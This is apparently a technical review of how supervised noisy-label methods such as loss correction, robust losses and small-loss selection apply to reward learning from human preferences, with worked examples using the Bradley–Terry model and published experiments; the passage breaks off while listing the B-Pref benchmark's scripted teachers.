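# Noisy-label methods in reward learning from preferences: the effect of small samples and non-i.i.d. data

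## Reward learning, noisy labels and the claim of poor transfer

Reinforcement learning gives an agent, such as a simulated robot, a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, and an agent can easily score well on a hand-written one without behaving as intended. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. They got it to walk on both legs by using 200 human judgements instead of the written reward.

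In reward learning from preferences, people, or AI systems standing in for them, compare two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns to score behaviour in agreement with their answers, some of which are wrong. Supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, has many methods for handling wrong labels, and several look easy to apply to reward learning. But some researchers have said that these methods transfer poorly, because preference data are scarce and violate the methods' assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

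### From a comparison to a loss

The form of reward learning now in general use goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They cut the agent's behaviour into segments, video clips one to two seconds long, and showed them to contractors in pairs. A contractor could prefer one segment, call the two equal, or call them incomparable, in which case the pair was discarded. A pair with its label is called a comparison. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair, and the experiments with human feedback required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

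The reward model gives a number to every time step, and the reward R of a segment is the sum over its steps. To connect rewards with answers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = R(A) − R(B)

The difference m is called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings in the same way, to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

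Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose A is the better segment, and the model scores A at 5 and B at 3, a margin of 2. If the label correctly names A, the loss is −ln 0.881, or 0.127. If the label is flipped, the loss is −ln 0.119, or 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin determines how strongly each label affects learning. Its size equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, which is 0.119 for the correct label and 0.881 for the flipped one. A flipped label therefore has the most influence when the model is confident and right. It outweighs seven correct labels on pairs with a margin of 2 and 148 on pairs with a margin of 5, but counts for about as much as one on a near tie.

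### Comparisons gathered online and comparisons fixed in advance

In preference-based RL, the comparisons usually arrive while the agent is learning. Other methods usually build on PEBBLE, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues.

1. Before any feedback, the agent explores, earning an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A beginner's random twitching gives a teacher little to judge.
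2. In a feedback session, the program picks pairs of segments from the agent's experience and a teacher labels them. It can pick at random, or pick pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, or pairs whose predicted probability lies nearest to one half.
3. The reward model trains on all comparisons collected so far.
4. The program rescores the agent's whole stored experience with the new reward model, since scores left over from older models would destabilise learning.
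5. The agent acts and updates its policy under the new reward until the next feedback session, when the cycle returns to step 2.

The label budgets are small. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons on three locomotion tasks, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. In most experiments of this kind, the teacher is a script that reads the true reward, so researchers can inject errors at a chosen rate and measure the damage. PEBBLE trains naively, treating every label as correct. A wrong label distorts the reward model and, through it, the policy. Because the policy determines which behaviour the teacher sees next, the error also affects later comparisons.

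A reward model for a language model more often learns from a fixed dataset, with all the responses sampled and labelled before training starts. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one unchanging model, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and labelled the resulting 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Public datasets labelled by people or language models are of similar size. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list five, which range from 28,264 to 355,456 items. An automatic label checker flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the items in these datasets as suspect. The top figure should not be read as an error rate, because a checker of this sort also flags correct labels that are hard to predict. Because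 the dataset is fixed, what the reward model learns from a wrong label does not affect the other comparisons it trains on.

### What supervised learning has to offer

The standard map of the noisy-label literature is a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*. They open with the reason the field exists: a deep network can fit a training set with any share of corrupted labels, and then does badly on new data. Dropout, weight decay and the other everyday precautions reduce the problem without removing it. Their 62 methods fall into five groups, of which four matter here. (The remaining group changes the network's architecture, typically by adding a layer that learns how labels get corrupted, and is a close relative of loss correction.)

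Loss correction changes the training loss so that label errors cancel out on average, using the probability that a correct label is flipped to a wrong one. With many classes, this requires a matrix of probabilities. A comparison has only two possible labels, and if both are equally likely to be flipped, the matrix reduces to a single number, the error rate ε. Song and colleagues classify loss correction as a type of loss adjustment, along with methods that reweight or change suspect labels.

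A robust loss limits the influence of labels that the model finds very unlikely. The simplest is the mean absolute error, which for a comparison is the probability the model gave to the wrong side of the recorded label. In the example above, the correct label has a loss of 0.119 and the flipped one 0.881. The two losses add up to 1 at every margin, and a loss with a constant sum tolerates uniform errors. The two labels push the margin equally hard in opposite directions, so a flipped label cancels one correct label instead of seven. However, the model also learns only weakly from surprising labels that are correct, and Song and colleagues report that the mean absolute error does markedly worse on complicated data.

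Regularisation discourages the model from fitting any label too closely. Label smoothing, for instance, replaces a target of 1 with about 0.95, and mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. Both methods add little computation and need no knowledge of the label errors.

Small-loss selection trains only on items whose loss is low. It relies on the observation that networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels, so a wrong label tends to have a high loss early in training.

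| Family | What it needs from the data |
|---|---|
| Loss correction | An accurate error rate, which in practice means prior knowledge or some clean labels |
| Robust loss | Errors that strike at random and on fewer than half of the items; a problem simple enough to learn under a weaker signal |
| Regularisation | A moderate error rate, and usually some tuning |
| Small-loss selection | Enough data for the general pattern to show before memorising sets in; correct and wrong labels with clearly different losses |

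Preference comparisons meet some of these requirements fairly well. According to the survey, robust losses work best when there are few classes, and a comparison has only two, the minimum possible.

### When a label counts as wrong

Calling a preference label wrong assumes that there was a correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people sometimes choose the option with the lower reward, and at a reward margin of 2 they do so about 12 times in 100. If people do answer with these probabilities, the true margins still minimise the expected loss, and the size of a margin can be estimated from the share of contrary answers. A mistake in the stricter sense is an answer that the model doesn't account for, such as a slip of the finger.

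*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based RL, uses a simulated teacher that models Bradley–Terry randomness and label flips separately. The teacher draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant β that sets how random the draw is, then flips the result with probability ε. When β goes to infinity, the Bradley–Terry randomness disappears and the teacher is wrong only when a label is flipped. The benchmark's "mistake" teacher uses this setting with ε at 10%, and most later experiments on wrong labels in simulated control use some version of it.

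Label flips differ from the ordinary randomness in the Bradley–Terry model because their rate stays the same as the reward margin grows, so they distort large margins most. At a true margin of 2, a 10% flip rate raises the share of contrary answers from 11.9% to 19.5%, and naive training with unlimited data and a flexible model would learn a margin of 1.4. At a true margin of 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts one contrary answer in about 22,000, but flips raise this to one in ten, and the learned margin falls to 2.2. Christiano and colleagues, whose algorithm launched the field, already included a simple loss correction with a guessed rate. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people's chance of error does not fall to zero however obvious the choice. Half of all random answers are right, so this assumption builds a 5% error rate into the predicted probabilities.

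*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines N(A, B) as the probability that the teacher's label is the opposite of the correct one, given the features of segments A and B. If N is constant, every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled, and the errors are uniform flips. If N varies with the features, the errors are feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent or sample-wise noise. For example, a teacher might err more often when two segments look alike. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases for language models. In one, a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, which hardly any annotator will miss. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and annotators disagree about which is better. The paper treats the minority's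 answers as noise around a single true preference, though one could equally say that the annotators want different things.

If labels are flipped uniformly at a rate below one half, the majority answer on every pair is still correct, so enough comparisons will recover the correct order. When errors depend on features, the error rate can exceed one half on some kinds of pair even if the overall rate is low, and more data on those pairs only reinforces the wrong order.

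Whether a label counts as noise or ordinary randomness also depends on the definition of "correct". If the correct label is whichever side has the higher true reward, then Bradley–Terry randomness is itself feature-dependent noise, with an error rate of 12% at a margin of 2, 27% at a margin of 1 and nearly 50% close to a tie. Error rates reported for real people usually combine this randomness with other kinds of noise. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), five students with no background in robotics judged attempted backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. That figure includes disagreements due to carelessness, close calls and a different idea of a good backflip.

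### The claim and its two reasons

*RIME*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, is also the source of the claim of poor transfer, which Cheng and colleagues make twice. In their introduction, they list families of noisy-label methods, citing Song and colleagues, and say that using them effectively in preference-based RL is challenging. They argue that feedback is costly and therefore scarce, and that distribution shift during RL training undermines the methods' assumption of i.i.d. input data. In their review of related work, they again attribute the difficulty to "the limited sample sizes and the absence of i.i.d. of samples". Their only example is an earlier encoder–decoder method for preferences that needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments. Their list omits one of the survey's five families, loss adjustment, which includes loss correction.

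Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *TREND*, citing Cheng and colleagues. They write that noisy-label methods do not transfer easily "due to limited sample sizes", but leave out the objection that the data are not i.i.d. The citation adds no evidence. Both groups then built their own methods on small-loss selection, one of the families said to transfer badly.

Other researchers in the area make different criticisms. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) says that recent preference-based RL methods do draw on robust deep learning, but that they rely on prior knowledge of what correct preferences look like, need extra training, or let false labels spread when examples are blended. *CleanRM*, which concerns fixed datasets, calls the classical methods "directly applicable" but criticizes them for assuming the same error rate everywhere.

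The number of comparisons described as "limited" varies widely. Cheng and colleagues used 100 when the students judged backflips. With scripted teachers, they used between 500, for a simulated walker with few wrong labels, and 80,000, for a robot arm that has to hammer in a nail while 30% of the labels are wrong. The largest of these numbers exceeds both the smallest of the language-model datasets above and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a common benchmark for noisy-label methods. However, these counts overstate how much information the comparisons provide. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, each comparison covers two segments of 50 time steps, so the model has to learn about 100 separate rewards from a single either-or answer.

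Theory gives the sample-size objection some support. Song and colleagues quote a guarantee for robust losses in which the gap to the best possible classifier depends partly on the term 2√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5%, the term is 0.011 for 50,000 examples and 0.077 for 1,000. But small samples also hurt naive training, so the claim of poor transfer holds only if they hurt the borrowed methods more. They could, because a handful of comparisons gives a poor estimate of the error rate, and a selection method that discards a third of 500 labels leaves few to learn from.

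The other reason given is that the data are not i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Data are i.i.d. when every item comes from the same distribution and, once that distribution is known, knowing one item doesn't help predict another. Data can violate either condition without violating the other.

The comparisons used to train PEBBLE's walker are not identically distributed. In early feedback sessions the teacher compares ways of falling over, and in later ones ways of walking. The distribution would change between early and late sessions even if the program picked every pair at random within its session. This is the distribution shift that Cheng and colleagues have in mind. It is a particular problem for small-loss selection, because even a correct label can have a high loss when the model has never seen that kind of behaviour.

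The dataset of Aouad and colleagues contains 300,000 comparisons that are identically distributed but not independent. They come in blocks of 300 that share a prompt, so anything peculiar to that prompt affects the whole block. For learning about prompts in general, the dataset is closer to 1,000 items than to 300,000. This dependence arises without any policy change or shift over time.

In online preference-based RL, the comparisons may be neither independent nor identically distributed. When the program picks pairs on which its reward models disagree, the labels from one session help determine which pairs it asks about in the next, so the comparisons depend on earlier labels and their distribution shifts. The label errors can still be i.i.d., because a "mistake" teacher flips each label independently with a fixed probability. A method that makes assumptions only about the label errors may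 therefore work under a shift that causes a method relying on stable losses to fail.

Cheng and colleagues did not draw these distinctions, and did not need to, because they made the claim in passing to motivate a new algorithm. They did not test it by varying sample size or distribution shift. Evidence for or against it has to come from studies that applied noisy-label methods to preference data. The simplest case is loss correction with a known error rate, where the main risk is having too few comparisons.

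## Correcting for a known error rate when comparisons are few

Take the simplest kind of error: uniform flips whose rate ε is known. Let σ stand for the logistic function, so that σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A when A's reward exceeds B's by the margin m. A label naming A can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or the annotator preferred B and a flip reversed the answer. Adding the two probabilities gives

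q = (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)

q stays between ε and 1 − ε however large the margin is. Naive training ignores these bounds and fits σ(m) directly to the labels. Loss correction accounts for them by changing either the loss or the prediction.

### Changing the loss or changing the prediction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, changed the loss. Write ℓ(m) = −ln σ(m) for the ordinary loss when the label names A, and ℓ(−m) for the loss when it names B. They looked for a new loss whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If both labels flip at the same rate, it is

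corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 2, the ordinary losses are 0.127 for a correct label and 2.127 for a flipped one. With an error rate ε of 0.1, the corrected losses are −0.123 and 2.377. Nine labels in ten are correct, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, which equals the ordinary loss for a correct label.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to many classes under the name backward correction. They also presented forward correction, which changes the prediction. The model computes σ(m), converts it to q with the formula above, and incurs a loss of −ln q. The forward loss is a biased estimate of the clean loss, but it has a weaker property that is usually enough. Patrini and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible model, the forward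 loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean labels.

The two corrections behave differently on single labels. The table shows, for ε = 0.1, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, which is how strongly one label affects the fit.

| Training | Margin 2, label agrees with model | Margin 2, label contradicts model | Margin 5, label agrees | Margin 5, label contradicts |
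|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Backward correction | 0.244 | 1.006 | 0.132 | 1.118 |
| Forward correction | 0.104 | 0.430 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

With either forward or backward correction, a contradicting label pulls on the margin as strongly as about four agreeing labels when the margin is 2, and as strongly as eight or nine when it is 5. In naive training, the ratios are about 7 and 148. The corrected ratios match the odds of getting an agreeing rather than a contradicting label when the margin is correct, so the pulls balance on average at that margin. Forward correction produces these ratios by weakening the pull of contradicting labels, while backward correction does so by adding a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the strength of every label's pull.

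Backward correction is hazardous when comparisons are few. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the backward loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as the margin m grows. In a large dataset, contrary labels on similar pairs limit the margin. A network flexible enough to fit a few hundred labels one by one does not face this limit, so training keeps widening the margins until regularisation or early stopping intervenes. Naive training also widens margins in this situation, but its gradient shrinks as they grow. Patrini and colleagues usually got better results from forward correction on image data. They suspected a numerical cause because their theorems guarantee that both methods are optimal with infinite data, but that guarantee does not cover a dataset of 500 comparisons.

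Neither correction needs the comparisons to be i.i.d., because the flips cancel within each comparison, whatever the two segments show and however the program picked them. The main guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues assumes i.i.d. examples, but they also describe an online version in which an adversary chooses the sequence of examples and only the flips have to be independent. A policy that changes during training is a much milder case. When ε is known and constant, the distribution shift that Cheng and colleagues cite is therefore no obstacle to loss correction, although the shortage of comparisons remains a problem.

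### From the 10% rule to robust DPO

Christiano and colleagues used a forward correction that assumes people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a label naming A becomes 0.9σ(m) + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 + 0.9σ(m), which is the formula for q with ε = 0.05. At a margin of 5, a contradicting label then weighs as much as 17 agreeing ones instead of 148. They used the correction with about 700 human comparisons per simulated-robot task, under a changing policy, and list it among several modifications that helped in early experiments.

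Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, brought backward correction to language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Robust DPO puts the margin between the two responses' rewards into the corrected loss.

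Their error bound covers models whose log-probabilities are linear in d features. The distance between the learned and the optimal parameters is at most of the order of

1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of comparisons and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins the model can produce. Clean labels give the same bound without the factor 1 − 2ε. Flips therefore multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The result assumes that ε is known and that the starting model's responses cover the whole feature space.

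In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while naive DPO got 0.88. A variant with a separate reward model reached 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without it. Since the reward cannot exceed 1, a loss of accuracy would be hard to see on this task.

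They also tested label smoothing, under the name conservative DPO. It combines the same two losses as backward correction, but with a plus sign instead of a minus, so it moves the margins in the opposite direction. With a true margin of 2, 10% flips and unlimited data, naive training learns a margin of 1.4. Label smoothing learns one of about 1.1, which is what naive training would learn if the labels went through the flips twice. In the film-review experiment, smoothing did worse than naive training for DPO (0.83 against 0.88) but better for the separate reward model (0.87 against 0.78). The second result suggests that keeping margins small can by itself help on a finite dataset, even when it biases them further.

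Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from robust DPO in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons, gave robust DPO the true flip rate, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers against reference responses. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO won 79.7% of the time on Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues and naive DPO won 79.6%. On UltraFeedback, robust DPO won 55.2% of the time and naive DPO won 55.5%. One possible reason is that training for a single pass left the margins small. At a margin of zero, the corrected gradient is the naive gradient multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the two methods start in the same direction.

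There is some doubt about this null result because the paper's appendix prints the robust DPO loss with the wrong sign, which turns it into a form of label smoothing. But the errors may be only in the text, since the printed formula for conservative DPO is also wrong and would have trained the model backwards, which the scores rule out.

### What flips cost in comparisons

As a rule of thumb, n comparisons with error rate ε have an effective sample size of n(1 − 2ε)². If a label counts as +1 when it names A and −1 when it names B, the average label on a clean pair is 2σ(m) − 1, and flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ε. When the pair is close, flips barely change the spread of labels around the average. At an error rate of 30%, the average falls to 40% of its clean value, so an equally reliable estimate takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels.

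The rule is exact only for ties. At wider margins, clean labels nearly all agree, which makes them very informative, and flips destroy more of that information. The exact ratio of statistical (Fisher) information about the margin is (1 − 2ε)² × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / (q(1 − q)). The table applies both formulas to 1,000 comparisons.

| Error rate ε | Effective sample size, close pairs | Effective sample size, margin 2.2 (90% agreement) | Noisy labels worth 1,000 clean ones, close pairs |
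|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 640 | 390 | 1,563 |
| 0.2 | 360 | 168 | 2,778 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 64 | 6,250 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 15 | 25,000 |

Both columns of effective sample sizes assume that label flips are uniform and independent, that comparisons are otherwise independent, that ε is known and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The usual simulated teacher violates the last assumption because its only errors are flips. One clean label from such a teacher is enough to determine the order of a pair, but at ε = 0.3 it takes a majority vote among 15 labels to determine it with 95% confidence.

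The same error rate hurts small datasets more because they have fewer comparisons to lose. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful–harmless data are noisy. If 25% of the labels were flipped uniformly at random, the dataset's 170,000 comparisons would still be worth about 42,000 clean ones. At the same rate, the 1,400 comparisons that Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE on the task with the most feedback would be worth 350.

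But the information is missing from the labels, so naive training can't use it either. Im and Li proved a guarantee for naive training that holds for flip rates up to a limit below one half. The gap between that limit and one half shrinks as the dataset grows, in proportion to √(ln N / N) for N comparisons. That expression is 0.083 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.011 for 100,000.

How much correction can improve on naive training depends on the margins between the segments' rewards. On close pairs, flips shrink all margins by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. Correction reverses this, which changes neither the order of the segments nor the relative sizes of their rewards. Christiano and colleagues discarded the overall scale anyway by rescaling the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before passing them to the agent.

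Flips compress wide margins unevenly. Suppose segment A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so A beats C by 4. With 10% flips, training without correction pushes these margins toward 1.4, 1.4 and 2.0. No reward function can produce all three, because A's margin over C must equal the sum of the other two. The fitted model is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Patrini and colleagues note that very flexible classifiers need no correction in principle, given enough examples. A reward model is never that flexible, however large its network, because every margin has to be a difference between two rewards.

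### Why the error rate is hard to learn

All of this assumes that ε is known. One way to estimate it is to audit a sample of labels. If an auditor checks 50 labels and finds 15 wrong, the estimate is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.43. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is then between 1.5 and 7. Checking 500 labels narrows that range to between 2.1 and 3.1. But 500 reliable labels on close pairs provide as much information as about 3,100 noisy ones at this error rate, which is more than many robot experiments collect in total, and they could be used to train the reward model directly.

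Overestimating the error rate can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 0.3 and the true margin is 1, so that 59% of the labels name the better option. Correcting with a rate of 0.17 gives a margin of 0.6, which is too small but closer than the 0.4 estimated without correction. Correcting with a rate of 0.43 limits the predicted agreement on any pair to 57%, so no finite margin fits the labels and training keeps increasing the margin until something else stops it.

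An audit can overestimate ε even if the auditor makes no mistakes, because ε covers only flips beyond the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. On pairs with a margin of 1, an auditor who counts that randomness as error reports a rate of 0.27 even when no labels are flipped. With ε set to 0.27, the corrected model cannot predict agreement above 73%, so fitting the observed 73% requires an infinite margin. For the same reason, the 40% disagreement among Cheng and colleagues' students is not a suitable value of ε to use in a loss.

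Researchers who don't know the error rate usually choose one by cross-validation, as Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. suggest. They train with several values of ε and keep the one that does best on held-out labels. Those labels are also noisy, so at a true error rate of 0.3, a 5-percentage-point gain in accuracy on clean labels appears as a 2-point gain on noisy ones. With 200 held-out comparisons, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 3.5 points.

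The reward model could also estimate ε along with the rewards, but the two are hard to tell apart. For small margins, q is approximately 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)m/4, so the data determine only the product of 1 − 2ε and the margin. A pair with margin 1 and ε = 0.25 is labelled in favour of A 61.6% of the time, as is a pair with margin 0.47 and no flips. Im and Li analyse both flips and annotators whose answers are more random because their rewards are divided by a constant, and the guarantees for the two kinds of noise are nearly identical.

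Telling the two explanations apart requires pairs with wide margins, because flips impose a ceiling on agreement and a smaller reward scale does not. In the example, when the margin is twice as wide, the flip explanation predicts 69% agreement and the small-reward explanation predicts 72%, so distinguishing them at two standard errors takes about 1,000 comparisons. When the margin is four times as wide, the predictions are 74% and 87%, and about 50 comparisons are enough. Even these figures assume that the relative widths are already known.

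Researchers who study noisy labels call such clear-cut items anchor points, and Patrini and colleagues call them "perfect examples". The correct label of an anchor point is certain, so any contrary labels on it must be errors, and their share is the error rate. To find anchor points without clean labels, Patrini and colleagues train a network as if the noisy labels were correct, pick the inputs it classifies most confidently, and take the gap between its confidence and 1 as the error rate. This requires the network's probabilities to be accurate at the extremes. A network that has memorised a small dataset is nearly certain about every input, so the estimated error rate is close to zero.

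On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, the estimator failed under heavy noise. Forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true rates but only 15.9% with estimated ones. Patrini and colleagues suspected that the small number of images per class was the cause. On two-class film reviews, the estimated rates came much closer to matching the true ones.

For comparisons, an anchor is a pair with such a clear winner that everyone should agree, such as a robot walking paired with one lying on its back. The margin has to be large because Bradley–Terry randomness inflates the estimated error rate. The increase is less than one percentage point at a margin of 5, but at a margin of 2 a true rate of 10% appears as 20%. Query rules that favour pairs with predicted probabilities near one half supply few anchors. An experimenter could add some deliberately, but 50 anchors give an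 interval as wide as the audit of 50 labels did. Anchors also measure the error rate only on easy pairs, which equals the overall rate if errors are uniform.

### Why one rate is enough for randomly ordered pairs

Loss correction needs fewer error rates for comparisons than for images with many classes. With c classes, it needs c(c − 1) flip probabilities, which is 9,900 for CIFAR-100 and two for binary labels. Natarajan and colleagues accordingly allow different rates for positive and negative labels. In a comparison, "positive" just means that the better item came first. Suppose an annotator favours whichever item comes first, and errs on 10% of the pairs whose better item is first and 20% of those whose better item is second. If a coin toss decides the order, every pair has the same average error rate of 15%. The loss depends only on the margin in favour of the recorded winner, not on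 the order, so a single ε of 0.15 fully describes the errors.

In a lemma, Nishimori and colleagues equate label noise that depends on which item is better with uniform flips at the rate πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂. Here π is the share of pairs whose first item is better, ε₁ is the error rate in those pairs, and ε₂ is the error rate when the second item is better. The lemma holds for any score that changes sign when the items swap places, as a reward difference does.

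The lemma is somewhat stronger than its proof supports. The proof shows that the average error rates agree if the pairs are shuffled after labelling, but uniform flips require every pair to have the same error rate. In the paper's motivating case, an annotator favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, all the errors fall on pairs where GPT-4 did worse, and shuffling the pairs later does not spread the errors out. The reduction to one parameter holds if the order was random when the annotator saw the pair. Otherwise the errors are feature-dependent, a case the paper elsewhere excludes from its analysis.

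### Correcting without a global rate

Even a single overall error rate can be hard to obtain, and a worst-case analysis does not remove the need for it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows an adversary to alter a share ε of the data arbitrarily, but its algorithm still needs ε as an input to decide how many badly fitting comparisons to drop.

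A symmetric loss, such as the mean absolute error, has the same minimiser for every ε below one half. For such a loss, ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K, so the backward-corrected loss becomes (ℓ(m) − εK)/(1 − 2ε), which is the original loss shifted and rescaled. Nishimori and colleagues, who call the mean absolute error the sigmoid loss, tested it on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit had the higher reward. With 30% of labels flipped, the model trained with this loss ranked 80.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.2% for the ordinary logistic loss. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. It also led by 3 points with no flips added, so much of that advantage may be unrelated to the added noise. A symmetric loss also recovers only the order of the rewards, not their sizes.

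Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, replaced the global rate with a separate offset for every comparison. Their method, R3M, models the probability of the recorded label on comparison i as σ(mᵢ + δᵢ), where mᵢ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. A positive offset δᵢ explains a label that the rewards cannot. Left free, the offsets would explain everything, so R3M adds a penalty of λ times their absolute size, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting each offset to its best current value:

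δᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0}

With this value, whenever an offset is positive, mᵢ + δᵢ equals ln(1/λ − 1), the predicted probability of the label is 1 − λ, and the label's gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude λ. Labels with zero offsets have the same gradient as in naive training, with magnitude at most λ. R3M therefore amounts to naive training with each label's gradient capped at λ, which makes it a robust loss in another notation. With λ at 0.3, a flipped label on a pair with margin 5 has a gradient of magnitude 0.3 instead of 0.993.

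The accompanying theorem assumes a finite table of states and actions, bounded rewards, bounded offsets and at most s corrupted comparisons out of n. The squared error of the learned rewards is then at most proportional to s/n plus the number of table entries divided by n. This bound goes to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a constant 30% of labels are wrong, s/n stays at 0.3 no matter how much data is collected, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery under uniform flips.

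The bound also holds for naive training. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n comparisons, which is the same as λ = 1 in the formula above. At that setting every offset is zero, so R3M is identical to naive training. Any evidence that R3M improves on naive training must therefore come from the experiments.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with three kinds of scripted teacher, none of which flips labels uniformly. The scores are returns relative to an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. R3M beat naive training in nearly every setting. With a short-sighted teacher, which gives more weight to the end of each segment, it raised the score of a running robot called HalfCheetah from 0.69 to 0.79 at the strongest setting. With a teacher whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model at a high level of randomness,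 it raised the score of the four-legged Ant from 0.53 to 0.66. The second gain is odd because this teacher only divides all rewards by a constant, so naive training already uses the right model. The cap on each label's influence may have helped by acting as regularisation.

A third teacher reversed the answers on the pairs with the widest margins, where errors do the most damage. On HalfCheetah, naive training scored 0.94 and R3M scored 0.90 when the teacher reversed about 6% of the labels. When it reversed about 25%, naive training fell to 0.09 and R3M to 0.21. R3M's offsets are sparse, so they cannot absorb errors this frequent.

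Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO to train Llama-2 7B on unaltered human comparisons. Claude 3 judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's on 800 prompts. Adding R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries, with a standard error of about 1.7 points on each figure. R3M gave nonzero offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude 3's judgments matched the labels on those comparisons less often than on the rest.

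These shares are not estimates of ε, because the number of nonzero offsets depends on λ. The dialogue data are also the same helpful–harmless set for which Im and Li cite noise above 25%. R3M therefore replaces the unknown error rate with a penalty whose right value is also unknown. In the robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tuned their settings by the return of the resulting policy. Measuring that return requires the true reward, which preference learning is meant to work without.

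## Four borrowed methods tested on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues claimed that noisy-label methods transfer poorly, and they also ran the most direct test of that claim. They added four such methods to PEBBLE, one at a time: two robust losses, a regulariser and a form of small-loss selection. They trained agents with 30% of the labels wrong and compared the results with naive training and with their own algorithm, RIME. They did not test loss correction, although they had set the error rate themselves and could have supplied it exactly.

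### The teachers and the tasks

The labels came from the "mistake" teacher in the B-Pref benchmark. Lee and colleagues wrote six scripted teachers for it. One always names the segment with the higher true reward, and each of the others departs from that in a single way:

- The mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers.
- The stochastic teacher answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, at β = 1.
- The myopic teacher gives each time step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so a step 22 steps before the end of a segment counts for a tenth of the last step.
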